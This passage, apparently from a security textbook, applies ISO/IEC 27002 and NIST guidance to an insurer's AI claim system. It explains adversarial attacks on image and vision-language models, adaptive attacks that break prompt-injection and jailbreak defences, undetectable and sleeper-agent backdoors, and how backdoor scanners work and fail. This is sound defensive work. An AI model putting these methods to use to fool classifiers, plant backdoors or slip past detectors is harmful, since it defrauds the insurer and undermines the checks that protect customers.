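Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it is learning. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a version with a one-step attack in 2014. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT used the stronger repeated attack and expressed the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over all photos of [ maximise over δ: loss(f(x + δ, θ), y) ]

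The inner part finds the worst permitted alteration of each photo, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model grades even that version correctly. The two alternate throughout training because an alteration that fooled the model may no longer do so once the weights change.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, the photo set used in the poisoning tests, with attacks allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

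| Model | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these is the current best result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the model first in June 2026. RobustBench places a rival second because its score fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under another attack.

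Going from 0% to nearly 74% is a large improvement, but attacks still make the best model fail on about a fifth of the photos it would otherwise get right. The improvement also required a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Their best model learned from 300 million artificial images and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, even though the task involved only tiny pictures in ten categories.

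They also estimated that, with more computing, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the original labels no longer fitted. Part of the remaining gap at this limit therefore comes from invalid test images rather than from the models.

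### The cost in accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photos, about six points more than the leading hardened models. The RobustBench table makes the loss look smaller, at about one point for the best hardened model, because it compares that model with a much smaller ordinary one that had far less training data.

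The ImageNet results are the most useful for the insurer because they use the same limit as its draft requirement, 4 out of 255. ImageNet is a set of larger photos in 1,000 categories. The 30 hardened models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered photos and 46.7% under attack. Ordinary models of the same design averaged 8.5 points higher on unaltered photos, and only one hardened model beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points. Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources instead of retraining them, so differences in training methods account for some of the gap.

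A similar loss would cut the agreement between the insurer's November classifier and the assessors from 91.4% to about 83%, well below the minimum for release.

The insurer's 5% limit on successful attacks also looks ambitious. On ImageNet, attacks made the average hardened model misclassify about 36% of the photos it had previously got right. The insurer's task may well be easier, because it has five grades instead of 1,000 categories and counts only errors that raise the rating. Even so, when a test result is as low as the 3.8% in the November change record, the approvers should first check whether the attack was strong enough.

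Hardening is also specific to the limit used in training. A model trained to withstand faint changes across the whole photo may still fail when a bright sticker covers 2% of it. The insurer's requirement includes both kinds of change, so the training would have to include both.

### What the NIST profile advises

Task PW.3.3 of the NIST profile is to include adversarial samples in the training and testing data. Booth and colleagues give it medium priority, meaning it directly supports the security of model development but is not critically important compared with other tasks. They also recommend testing the samples and putting "appropriate guardrails" on their use.

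Medium priority is about right for training, given the drawbacks of hardening. But the task doesn't specify the kind of attack, the limit on changes to the input, or the robust accuracy to aim for. A team could satisfy the wording by adding 1,000 altered photos to the training folder once, which is much weaker than adversarial training. The classifier would learn to handle those photos, but an attacker would then calculate new changes against the new weights.

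Of the two uses of adversarial samples in PW.3.3, testing should take priority over training. Testing takes few resources and doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photos, so the insurer should do it even if it never hardens the classifier. The insurer needs to generate new samples for each monthly model, because a fixed set is weak for testing for the same reason it is weak for training.

The recommendation about guardrails makes sense because adversarial samples are hazardous data. If an alteration is so large that a scratch looks like a dent, the old grade is wrong and the classifier learns an error from the sample. The insurer should therefore have a person check some of the samples. It should also store them apart from customers' photos and record which models used them, because a later check for poisoning may well flag them otherwise.

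### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does, within a stated distance. Like the vote among 250 models that protects against poisoning, it relies on counting votes, but here a single model votes many times on one photo:

1. The service makes many copies of the photo and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each.
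2. The classifier grades all the copies.
3. The most common grade becomes the rating.

If an attacker shifts the photo slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds overlap so heavily that the vote cannot change very much. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far the photo can move before the winner might change:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

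R is the guaranteed radius, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The winning grade has a probability of at least p₁, and the runner-up has a probability of at most p₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Since the runner-up cannot have more than 1 − p₁, a simpler version is:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁)

With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 99% for the winning grade:

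R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

The service has to estimate p₁ from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 99%, it needs 688 noisy copies of each photo, all receiving the same grade. At 4,000 photos a month, this takes about 2.75 million gradings, which is manageable for a small classifier.

The guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, including those nobody has invented yet, but the radius allows only small changes. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 1.16 allows each to move by less than 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 4, the insurer's limit, gives a distance of about 6.1. Turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1.73, which is also outside the guarantee.

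The certificate therefore does not cover stickers. It also does not cover most changes of angle, cropping or lighting, because these greatly alter many pixel values. It does not show that the certified grade is correct or protect against poisoned training data. Noise of 0.5, half the distance from black to white, would also hide many of the scratches that the classifier is supposed to find.

Other methods can prove that a model resists changes up to a set limit on each pixel value, but they also reduce accuracy on unaltered photos. RobustBench includes a model from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8. Its accuracy on unaltered photos is only 44.73%.

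### Attacks on large vision-language models

Recent large vision-language models, which can describe a photo in words and answer questions about it, are still vulnerable to adversarial inputs, even though they were trained on far more images than any damage classifier. Replacing the insurer's classifier with one would therefore not eliminate the problem.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered photos so that a model would describe a different picture. They developed the changes using public image models, then tested the altered photos on commercial ones. The table shows how often the attack succeeded at three limits on how much each pixel value could change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

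| Model | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

In the main comparison, the attack success rate at limit 16 was 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 60% for GPT-6 Astra. A larger test with 1,000 image pairs gave 53% for Astra, so the figures in the table are probably a little high. A language model also judged whether each description was close enough to the target picture. When success required all the target's keywords, Astra's rate at limit 16 was only 21%.

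The newest OpenAI models seem harder to fool than GPT-5, on which the same attack succeeded every time at the low reasoning setting, although a different model judged those answers. More reasoning may not explain the improvement, since the older reasoning model o3 sometimes identified part of an image as odd and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

People are poor at spotting the changes. In a test where participants knew that some images were altered, they identified 42% of the altered ones at a perturbation limit of 16 and 27% at a limit of 8.

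Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report attack success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the target while they prepared the adversarial image. When they did query it during preparation, the best rate rose only to 97%. Limiting queries would therefore have made little difference.

Cleaning the image first helps only if the cleaning is drastic. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on older models, resaving the altered photos as compressed JPEG files reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. A stronger method uses an image generator to add noise to the photo and then rebuild it. Its strongest setting cut the success rate to 8% or less on all three models tested, but it came close to drawing a new picture, so the insurer's photo might lose the scratch or gain a new one.

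### Do real attackers compute perturbations?

Many security practitioners doubt that adversarial examples matter outside the laboratory. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incidents involving them. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that had left a security company's deep-learning detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the criminals had used decades-old tricks.

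Simple methods also did well in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries.

Published "real-world" attacks are not always good evidence of a threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases from MITRE's ATLAS and elsewhere. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that, for systems that detect network intrusions, most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

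The best evidence on the other side comes from Gmail. Google used a model, Magika, to identify the type of some attachments and send each to a suitable malware scanner. Nasr and colleagues found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they showed that such files could get past the whole detection system. The attack was easy because Google had published the model with the same weights that it used in Gmail. Google has since deployed a defence that forces even an attacker with ample resources to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

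Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that criminals have rarely used such attacks, because something easier usually works. Fooling Magika, however, was easier than hiding the malware from a specialised scanner. They recommend making a model robust enough that it is no longer the easiest part of the system to attack, even if some attacks remain possible.

The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the classifier overrates the damage to a scratched bumper, the insurer sees an ordinary mistake and has no reason to report an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say they "cannot prove it (yet)". The attacks have also become easier to carry out since 2023. Zhao and colleagues' method takes about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, and they published their code.

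The sceptics are still right about what the insurer should fix first. If no person looks at a small claim, an attacker has no reason to keep changes to the photo invisible. It is much simpler to send a photo of somebody else's wrecked car, or to have an image generator add a dent. The classifier would correctly rate the damage shown in either picture, so adversarial training would not help.

### The choice for the insurer

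The insurer has four main options.

| Option | What it stops | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden the classifier | Many alterations within the training limit | About nine times the training cost, and some accuracy | Larger alterations; photos of another car |
| Limit queries and delay the rating | Trial and error on the live service; quick copying of the classifier | Honest customers wait for an answer | Photos prepared on other models |
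| Add a second signal | False ratings that conflict with other evidence | Work to connect the systems; disputes when honest evidence disagrees | A customer with a dishonest garage |
| Keep a person on large claims | The largest losses | Assessors' time | Many small claims |

Hardening is the hardest measure to justify. At about 4,000 photos a month, an 8.5-point drop in accuracy means 4,080 more wrong grades a year. Even if hardening prevented the threat model's entire worst-case loss of €300,000 a year, the insurer would come out ahead only if each additional wrong grade cost less than about €74. In practice hardening would prevent only part of that loss, so the break-even figure would be lower.

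A second signal is the best place to start because it can also catch photos of the wrong car. The insurer's design already compares the rating with the garage's electronic estimate, so the service only has to send large mismatches to an assessor. The second signal should be one the customer cannot alter along with the photo. Another image classifier is a poor choice, since the same altered photo may well fool both.

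Under the €5,000 rule, an assessor already reviews large claims. The assessor only needs to see that the photo shows a scratch, not notice that someone has altered it. To discourage a series of small frauds, the insurer can also send a random 5% of smaller claims to an assessor. If an attacker files ten small claims, there is about a 40% chance that an assessor sees at least one.

Query limits are worth having because they take little effort to add. With a limit of ten photos a month per account, an attacker who needed 320 queries, as the winners of the phishing contest did, would need 32 accounts to finish within a month. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Facebook's spam detection also delays its results, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from them. The insurer can make its own model harder to learn from by showing customers its decision on the claim but not the damage rating.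 It should also keep the weights private, given what happened with Magika.

When a car has to recognize a road sign in a fraction of a second, there is no garage estimate to check the result against and no time for an assessor to review it. The car's makers therefore have a much stronger reason to accept the drawbacks of hardening the model.

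## Security testing and acceptance before release

Control 8.29 covers testing whether the insurer's planned defences work before customers depend on them. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends testing every new system, upgrade and version against a set of requirements. The tests should cover security functions such as logins and encryption, the code, and the configuration of surrounding components, including operating systems and firewalls. The amount of testing should match the importance of the system and the possible impact of the change, so a new login page needs far more testing than a change of font.

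A test plan contains a schedule, inputs with expected outputs, criteria for judging the results, and a decision on what to do next. For the test in which one customer requests another's claim, the plan might require that the test be run at every code change and every release, and that the release be stopped if the reply contains any of the other customer's data.

The development team runs these tests first. Other people then carry out acceptance testing to check that the system works "as expected and only as expected". The "only" is harder to check, because nobody can list everything a system should not do, and developers tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the code. ISO/IEC 27002 suggests code review to find security flaws, vulnerability scanning to find insecure configurations, and penetration testing (attacking the system with permission) to find insecure code and design.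 Before buying a product, the insurer should evaluate it against the same security requirements.

The test environment should match production as closely as possible, which is easy to get wrong with a model. If the insurer tests the full language model and then compresses the weights to save memory on the live servers, it releases a model that it hasn't tested. The test tools also need checking, because a web scanner whose password has expired reaches only the login page and reports no flaws.

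### What each kind of test finds and misses

| Test | When it runs | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | At every code change | Customers' text that reaches a database command | A missing ownership rule; a badly configured server |
| Dependency scanning | At every build, then daily | Packages with published vulnerabilities | Flaws and malicious releases that nobody has reported |
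| Dynamic testing (requests to a running copy) | Nightly and before release | Injection that works in practice; unsafe server settings | Pages the tool cannot reach; business rules it does not know |
| Fuzzing (large numbers of malformed inputs) | For hours or days on a test machine | Crashes and memory errors | Wrong results that cause no crash |
| Penetration testing | Before major releases | Several small weaknesses that work together | Whatever the testers had no time to try |

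Fuzzing suits the small C program that shrinks customers' photos. The fuzzer starts with a few valid photos, changes some bytes and runs the program on the result. If a changed file makes the program run code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. After millions of runs, it may produce a photo whose header gives a width of 10 pixels but whose data fills 10,000. The program writes past the end of its memory and crashes. The developers fix the error and keep the file as a permanent test. The fuzzer would not report an error that swapped two customers' photos, because the program would not crash.

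Penetration testers should start after the automated tools have finished, because the testers' time is the scarcest. Suppose claim numbers run in sequence, an error message confirms which numbers exist, and the telephone helpline accepts a claim number as proof of identity. A scanner might rate the first two flaws as minor and would miss the third. A person could combine all three to take over a stranger's account.

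### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

AI systems can now do much of this searching. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

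Later models went much further. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws its Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The model also wrote exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. One exploit chained four vulnerabilities to break out of a web browser and the protections around it.

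In November 2026 OpenAI described an AI pipeline that reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system behind most web servers, and built 948 working exploits that raise a local user's privileges (The Hacker News, *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run*, 2026). The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. The pipeline also produced a patch for each flaw (Markovic, *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, 2026). People were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, 2026).

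Attackers can find serious flaws without a large budget. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites used. It took six hours. The flaws that AI finds may also be worse than average. In *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Google found them more likely to let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely.

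The insurer should therefore use an AI system to search its own code for flaws before each major release, since strangers can do the same afterwards. OpenSSF (2026) published a guide to this in October. A working exploit proves that a finding is real, which a static analysis report often cannot do. But a long list of findings does not show that few flaws remain. To estimate what the AI system misses, the insurer can plant flaws, as DARPA did, in a copy of the web form and count how many the system finds. The insurer should run this test in an isolated environment, because models have attacked real companies during such tests.

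### Testing a model under the NIST profile

Practice PW.8 of the NIST profile extends testing to models, and both of its tasks have high priority. Task PW.8.1 is to decide which tests to run. Booth and colleagues list several tests that developers already use for software, such as unit, integration and penetration tests, and add adversarial testing and red teaming. Task PW.8.2 is to run the tests, record the problems and proposed remedies, and retest a model after retraining it or adding new data sources.

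The damage classifier therefore needs a full test every month. The language model changes less often, but the insurer should also retest it whenever its standing instructions or tools change, a case PW.8.2 does not mention.

In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to reach a stated goal. The insurer might give three testers two weeks to make the service pay into an account that is not in the customer's record. The testers write letters, watch how the service responds and change their approach. When they succeed, the developers fix the weakness and the testers try again. "See whether the model is safe" would be a poor goal, because nobody could tell when the testers had reached it.

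In automated adversarial evaluation, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, runs it on the system, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better attack. This takes little staff time, so the insurer can include it in the monthly pipeline. Booth and colleagues suggest automating tests where possible as part of regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. A fixed list of old attacks is useful for these regression tests.

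### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the language model passes all 3,000 tests in a run. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives:

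p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%, which allows up to 200 failures a day on a service with 200,000 daily requests. The team would need about 600,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. For the insurer's 4,000 photos a month, a bound of 0.1% allows up to four failures a month, which is easier to accept.

The tests also have to be independent. If the team takes 30 letters and has a language model reword each one 100 times, it gets 3,000 tests, but the 100 versions of a letter may all pass or fail together. In the worst case the effective sample size is 30, and the bound is about 10%.

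Similar reasoning applies when some failures are acceptable. The insurer's requirement allows attacks to raise the rating on at most 5% of 2,000 photos. In November attacks succeeded on 76 photos, or 3.8%, which gives an upper bound of about 4.6% on the true rate. A result of exactly 5% would satisfy the wording, but the true rate for that attack could easily be higher. If the insurer wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, it can accept at most 83 successful attacks.

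These bounds apply only to inputs like the ones in the test. An attacker chooses other inputs and, after finding one that works, can send it repeatedly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications and finds nothing wrong. But the firm has built in a backdoor and sells customers a small change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. A random sample of applications would almost never contain that change.

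### Attacks designed for the defence

An evaluation should include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from one leading conference. Seven made the gradient useless to standard attacks, but new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

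*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published language-model defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's limits). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
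|---|---|---|
| Extra or rearranged instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| A hidden check that attackers supposedly do not know about | 2 | 95% for one; every case for the other |

Comparing results within a single defence is more informative than comparing rates between defences, which is not valid because each test followed the set-up of the original paper. Against one of the trained models, 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive attacks. Against one of the hidden checks, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

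Human testers did better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the people because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, but real attackers benefit from numbers in the same way.

Nasr and colleagues also warn against letting a language model judge whether an attack has succeeded, because an attack can fool that model too. For payments, the insurer can check the payment log instead.

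The study used models that are now old, and newer ones resist prompt injection much better, so 90% is not a forecast for the insurer's next model. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is still a good reason to distrust a defence whose only evidence is a benchmark. The insurer should give its red team the design documents and ask any supplier to say who tried to break the defence, what they knew about it and how long they spent. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and do not count a defence as secure if a day on a GPU cluster defeats it. An insurer protecting €500 payments can reasonably accept a weaker standard.

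### Why a clean backdoor scan is weak evidence

Task PW.7.2 of the NIST profile includes a scan for backdoors, but no known method can reliably detect them in every model. For some kinds of model, there is a proof, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can do so.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe two kinds of undetectable backdoor. The first works with any classifier. A malicious trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, hidden in changes to the input that are too small to matter. If the signature is valid, the backdoored model returns the answer the trainer chose. Otherwise, it returns the original model's answer. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

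The second kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The trainer runs the normal training program on the normal data, but replaces the program's random numbers with specially chosen ones. Distinguishing the resulting model from a clean one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. They do not show that an attacker could do the same to a modern language model, or that ordinary backdoors are undetectable.

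As a precaution against this construction, if a supplier trains the insurer's next damage classifier, the insurer can choose the random seed itself and require deterministic training, so that an auditor can repeat the run. Fine-tuning a downloaded model protects less reliably, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature backdoors can survive further training.

A more recent proof, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), favours the defender when an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples during training, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the procedure and learn any rule that can be planted this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

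The result requires examples of inputs that contain the trigger. A defender usually has none before a release, so the result is more useful to investigators after an attack. It also does not apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. Its definition excludes attackers like the insurer's customers, who choose photos but not grades.

### What backdoor scanners have found

Further safety training does not solve the problem either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to usually write secure code but insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave a certain year. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors. Training on attacks made the backdoors harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

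Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner for this kind of backdoor. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger.
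2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks each piece by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, to make the output less varied and to make the normal answer unlikely.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. Two methods from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on most of the same models. For models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner's detection rate was 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan.

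It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, the formula for clean tests gives an upper bound of about 21% on the false alarm rate, so false alarms could still inconvenience a company that scans hundreds of models.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its backdoor scanner as one component among several, because it works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other types. A later paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), shows how the scanner can fail. It describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs sampled in a way similar to the scanner's first step was related to the backdoor.

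*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several search methods on about 800 backdoored models. The tester has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The best simple method tried about 24,000 words and word pieces one at a time and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

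The researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates, so this result is better than a real search would achieve. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an unknown two-token trigger could be any of about a billion combinations. A backdoor that responds to a topic may have no trigger word. In some models, so many random words caused the harmful behaviour that the trigger did not stand out. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, and the insurer could reject it for that reason.

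The newest method looks for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks tokens by a statistic calculated from the weights. One of the trigger's tokens ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, though both base models were small. An attacker who trained the model with the statistic in mind could push the trigger out of first place. The trigger was still visible in parts of the weights, but Khilar gives no rule for identifying it.

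False alarms limit the usefulness of even a good detector. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-ons for image generators, detected 96.55% of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. If a company scanned 10,000 add-ons and 10 had a backdoor, it would get about 10 correct warnings and 1,090 false ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

The downloaded language model is still worth scanning, because a scan takes the insurer little effort and may catch a careless attacker. However, a clean result is a poor reason to raise the payment ceiling. The damage classifier needs a different approach, since most of these tools work on text. The insurer trains that model itself and can get more from its checks on the photos.

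### The insurer's release gate

The insurer sets its thresholds before anyone sees the results, so that a deadline cannot move them. The figures below are examples.

| Test | Threshold | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and dependency scan | No unresolved high-severity finding | Fix and rerun |
| Requests for another customer's claim | Server refuses all of them | Stop the release |
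| Fuzzing of the photo program | No crash in 24 hours | Fix, keep the file as a test and restart the 24 hours |
| Penetration test, before major releases | No route to other customers' data or money | Fix, then have the testers repeat the attack |
| Classifier on unaltered photos | Agrees with assessors on at least 90% | Keep last month's weights |
| Classifier under adaptive attack | Rating rises on at most 83 of 2,000 photos | Keep last month's weights |
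| Payment limits, with a script requesting every forbidden payment in place of the language model | No forbidden payment goes through | Stop the release |
| Red team and automated attacks on the language model | No harm beyond what the risk owner has accepted | Repair and retest, or release without the payment tool |
| Backdoor scan of downloaded and fine-tuned weights | No candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour | Isolate the model and investigate |
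| Hash of the weights file | Released file matches the tested one | Reject the file |

The test with the script is the strongest evidence in the table about the language model. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the model, whether through a letter or a backdoor, and checks what ordinary code still prevents. The team can write down every limit and test the values on both sides of it, such as €500.00 and €500.01. The result stays valid when the model changes, as long as the code around it stays the same.

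Some test failures will conflict with a business deadline. If the head of claims wants to release anyway, the risk owner can approve a documented exception with an expiry date. Neither the developers nor the person who wants the release should be able to grant the exception alone.

Keeping last month's weights is not always safe. If the red team finds a stronger attack in December, November's classifier may also fail the new test, even though it passed the old one. The insurer then has no approved model and should send every claim to an assessor until it has one.

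## Handling vulnerabilities after release

Some flaws will get past the insurer's release tests, and a customer or security researcher may be the first to notice one. Control 8.8, on technical vulnerabilities, therefore covers preparations the insurer should make before anyone finds a flaw. The insurer needs an inventory of its software that gives each program's vendor and version, where it runs and who is responsible for it. It also needs a public point of contact, so that an outsider who finds a flaw in the web form knows where to report it. ISO/IEC 27002 suggests considering rewards for people who report flaws.

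When a report arrives, the insurer verifies it, decides how urgent it is, fixes the flaw, tests the fix and releases it. ISO/IEC recommend setting a timeline in advance, addressing the highest-risk systems first, and logging every step. If no fix exists yet, the insurer can switch off the affected feature, restrict access to it, monitor it more closely, or block known attacks with a filter in front of it ("virtual patching"). The secure updates and log reviews in control 8.28 support this work. The NIST framework also recommends finding the root cause (RV.3.1) and searching the rest of the software for similar flaws (RV.3.3).

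### CVE identifiers and severity scores

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known flaw in a product its own identifier. Suppliers and customers can use the identifier to match reports and scanner results to the same flaw. The insurer compares new entries with its bill of materials to see which of its packages need an update. A flaw in the insurer's own web form would not normally get an identifier, since nobody else can install the form. Under a similar policy, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its servers.

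An identifier does not say how urgent a flaw is, a point that speakers made at a forum of the CVE Program (2026) in July. Many organisations start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Take an SQL injection flaw that lets any logged-in customer read every claim but change nothing. In version 3.1 of the system:

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
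score = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5

The 0.56 stands for a complete loss of confidentiality. The four factors after 8.22 mean that the attacker can work over the internet, needs no special conditions, needs an ordinary account, and does not need a victim to click anything. A score of 6.5 counts as medium, but the insurer should still treat the flaw as urgent because the formula has no term for the number of people whose data is exposed. The formula also has no term for an attack's success rate, so it is poorly suited to an attack that fools a classifier on one photo in 25.

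### An injection flaw and a poisoned classifier

Suppose two reports reach the insurer in the same week in November. A researcher reports that the page where customers search their claims by garage also shows other people's claims. An assessor reports that three scratched cars with the same yellow sticker all received the highest damage rating. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Injection flaw | Poisoned classifier |
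|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Repeat the attack on a test copy, where it works every time | Add the sticker to 500 photos of lightly damaged cars; the rating rises on 310, compared with 9 for a different sticker |
| Contain | Switch off the search page | Send every claim to an assessor |
| Locate | One line that joins text into a query | 40 photos from 14 accounts |
| Repair | Use placeholders | Restore older weights, remove the photos and retrain |
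| Test | A new test fails on the old code and passes on the new | The full release gate, plus the sticker test |
| Search for others | Static analysis finds two similar queries | Look for other triggers, with no reliable method |
| Time needed | One afternoon | Three weeks |

The new test will catch the injection flaw if it returns to that page, but the insurer still has to search its logs for signs that somebody used the flaw before the researcher did.

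The second incident takes longer, mainly because nobody can find the fault by reading the weights. The team can instead run the 500 photos through every version stored in the model registry. The sticker affects September's model but not August's, so the photos added in September are the most likely cause. Earlier photos may also be involved, because an attacker might have added a few each month until there were enough to have an effect. Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data can activate poison that had little effect before. The team should therefore search the whole folder.

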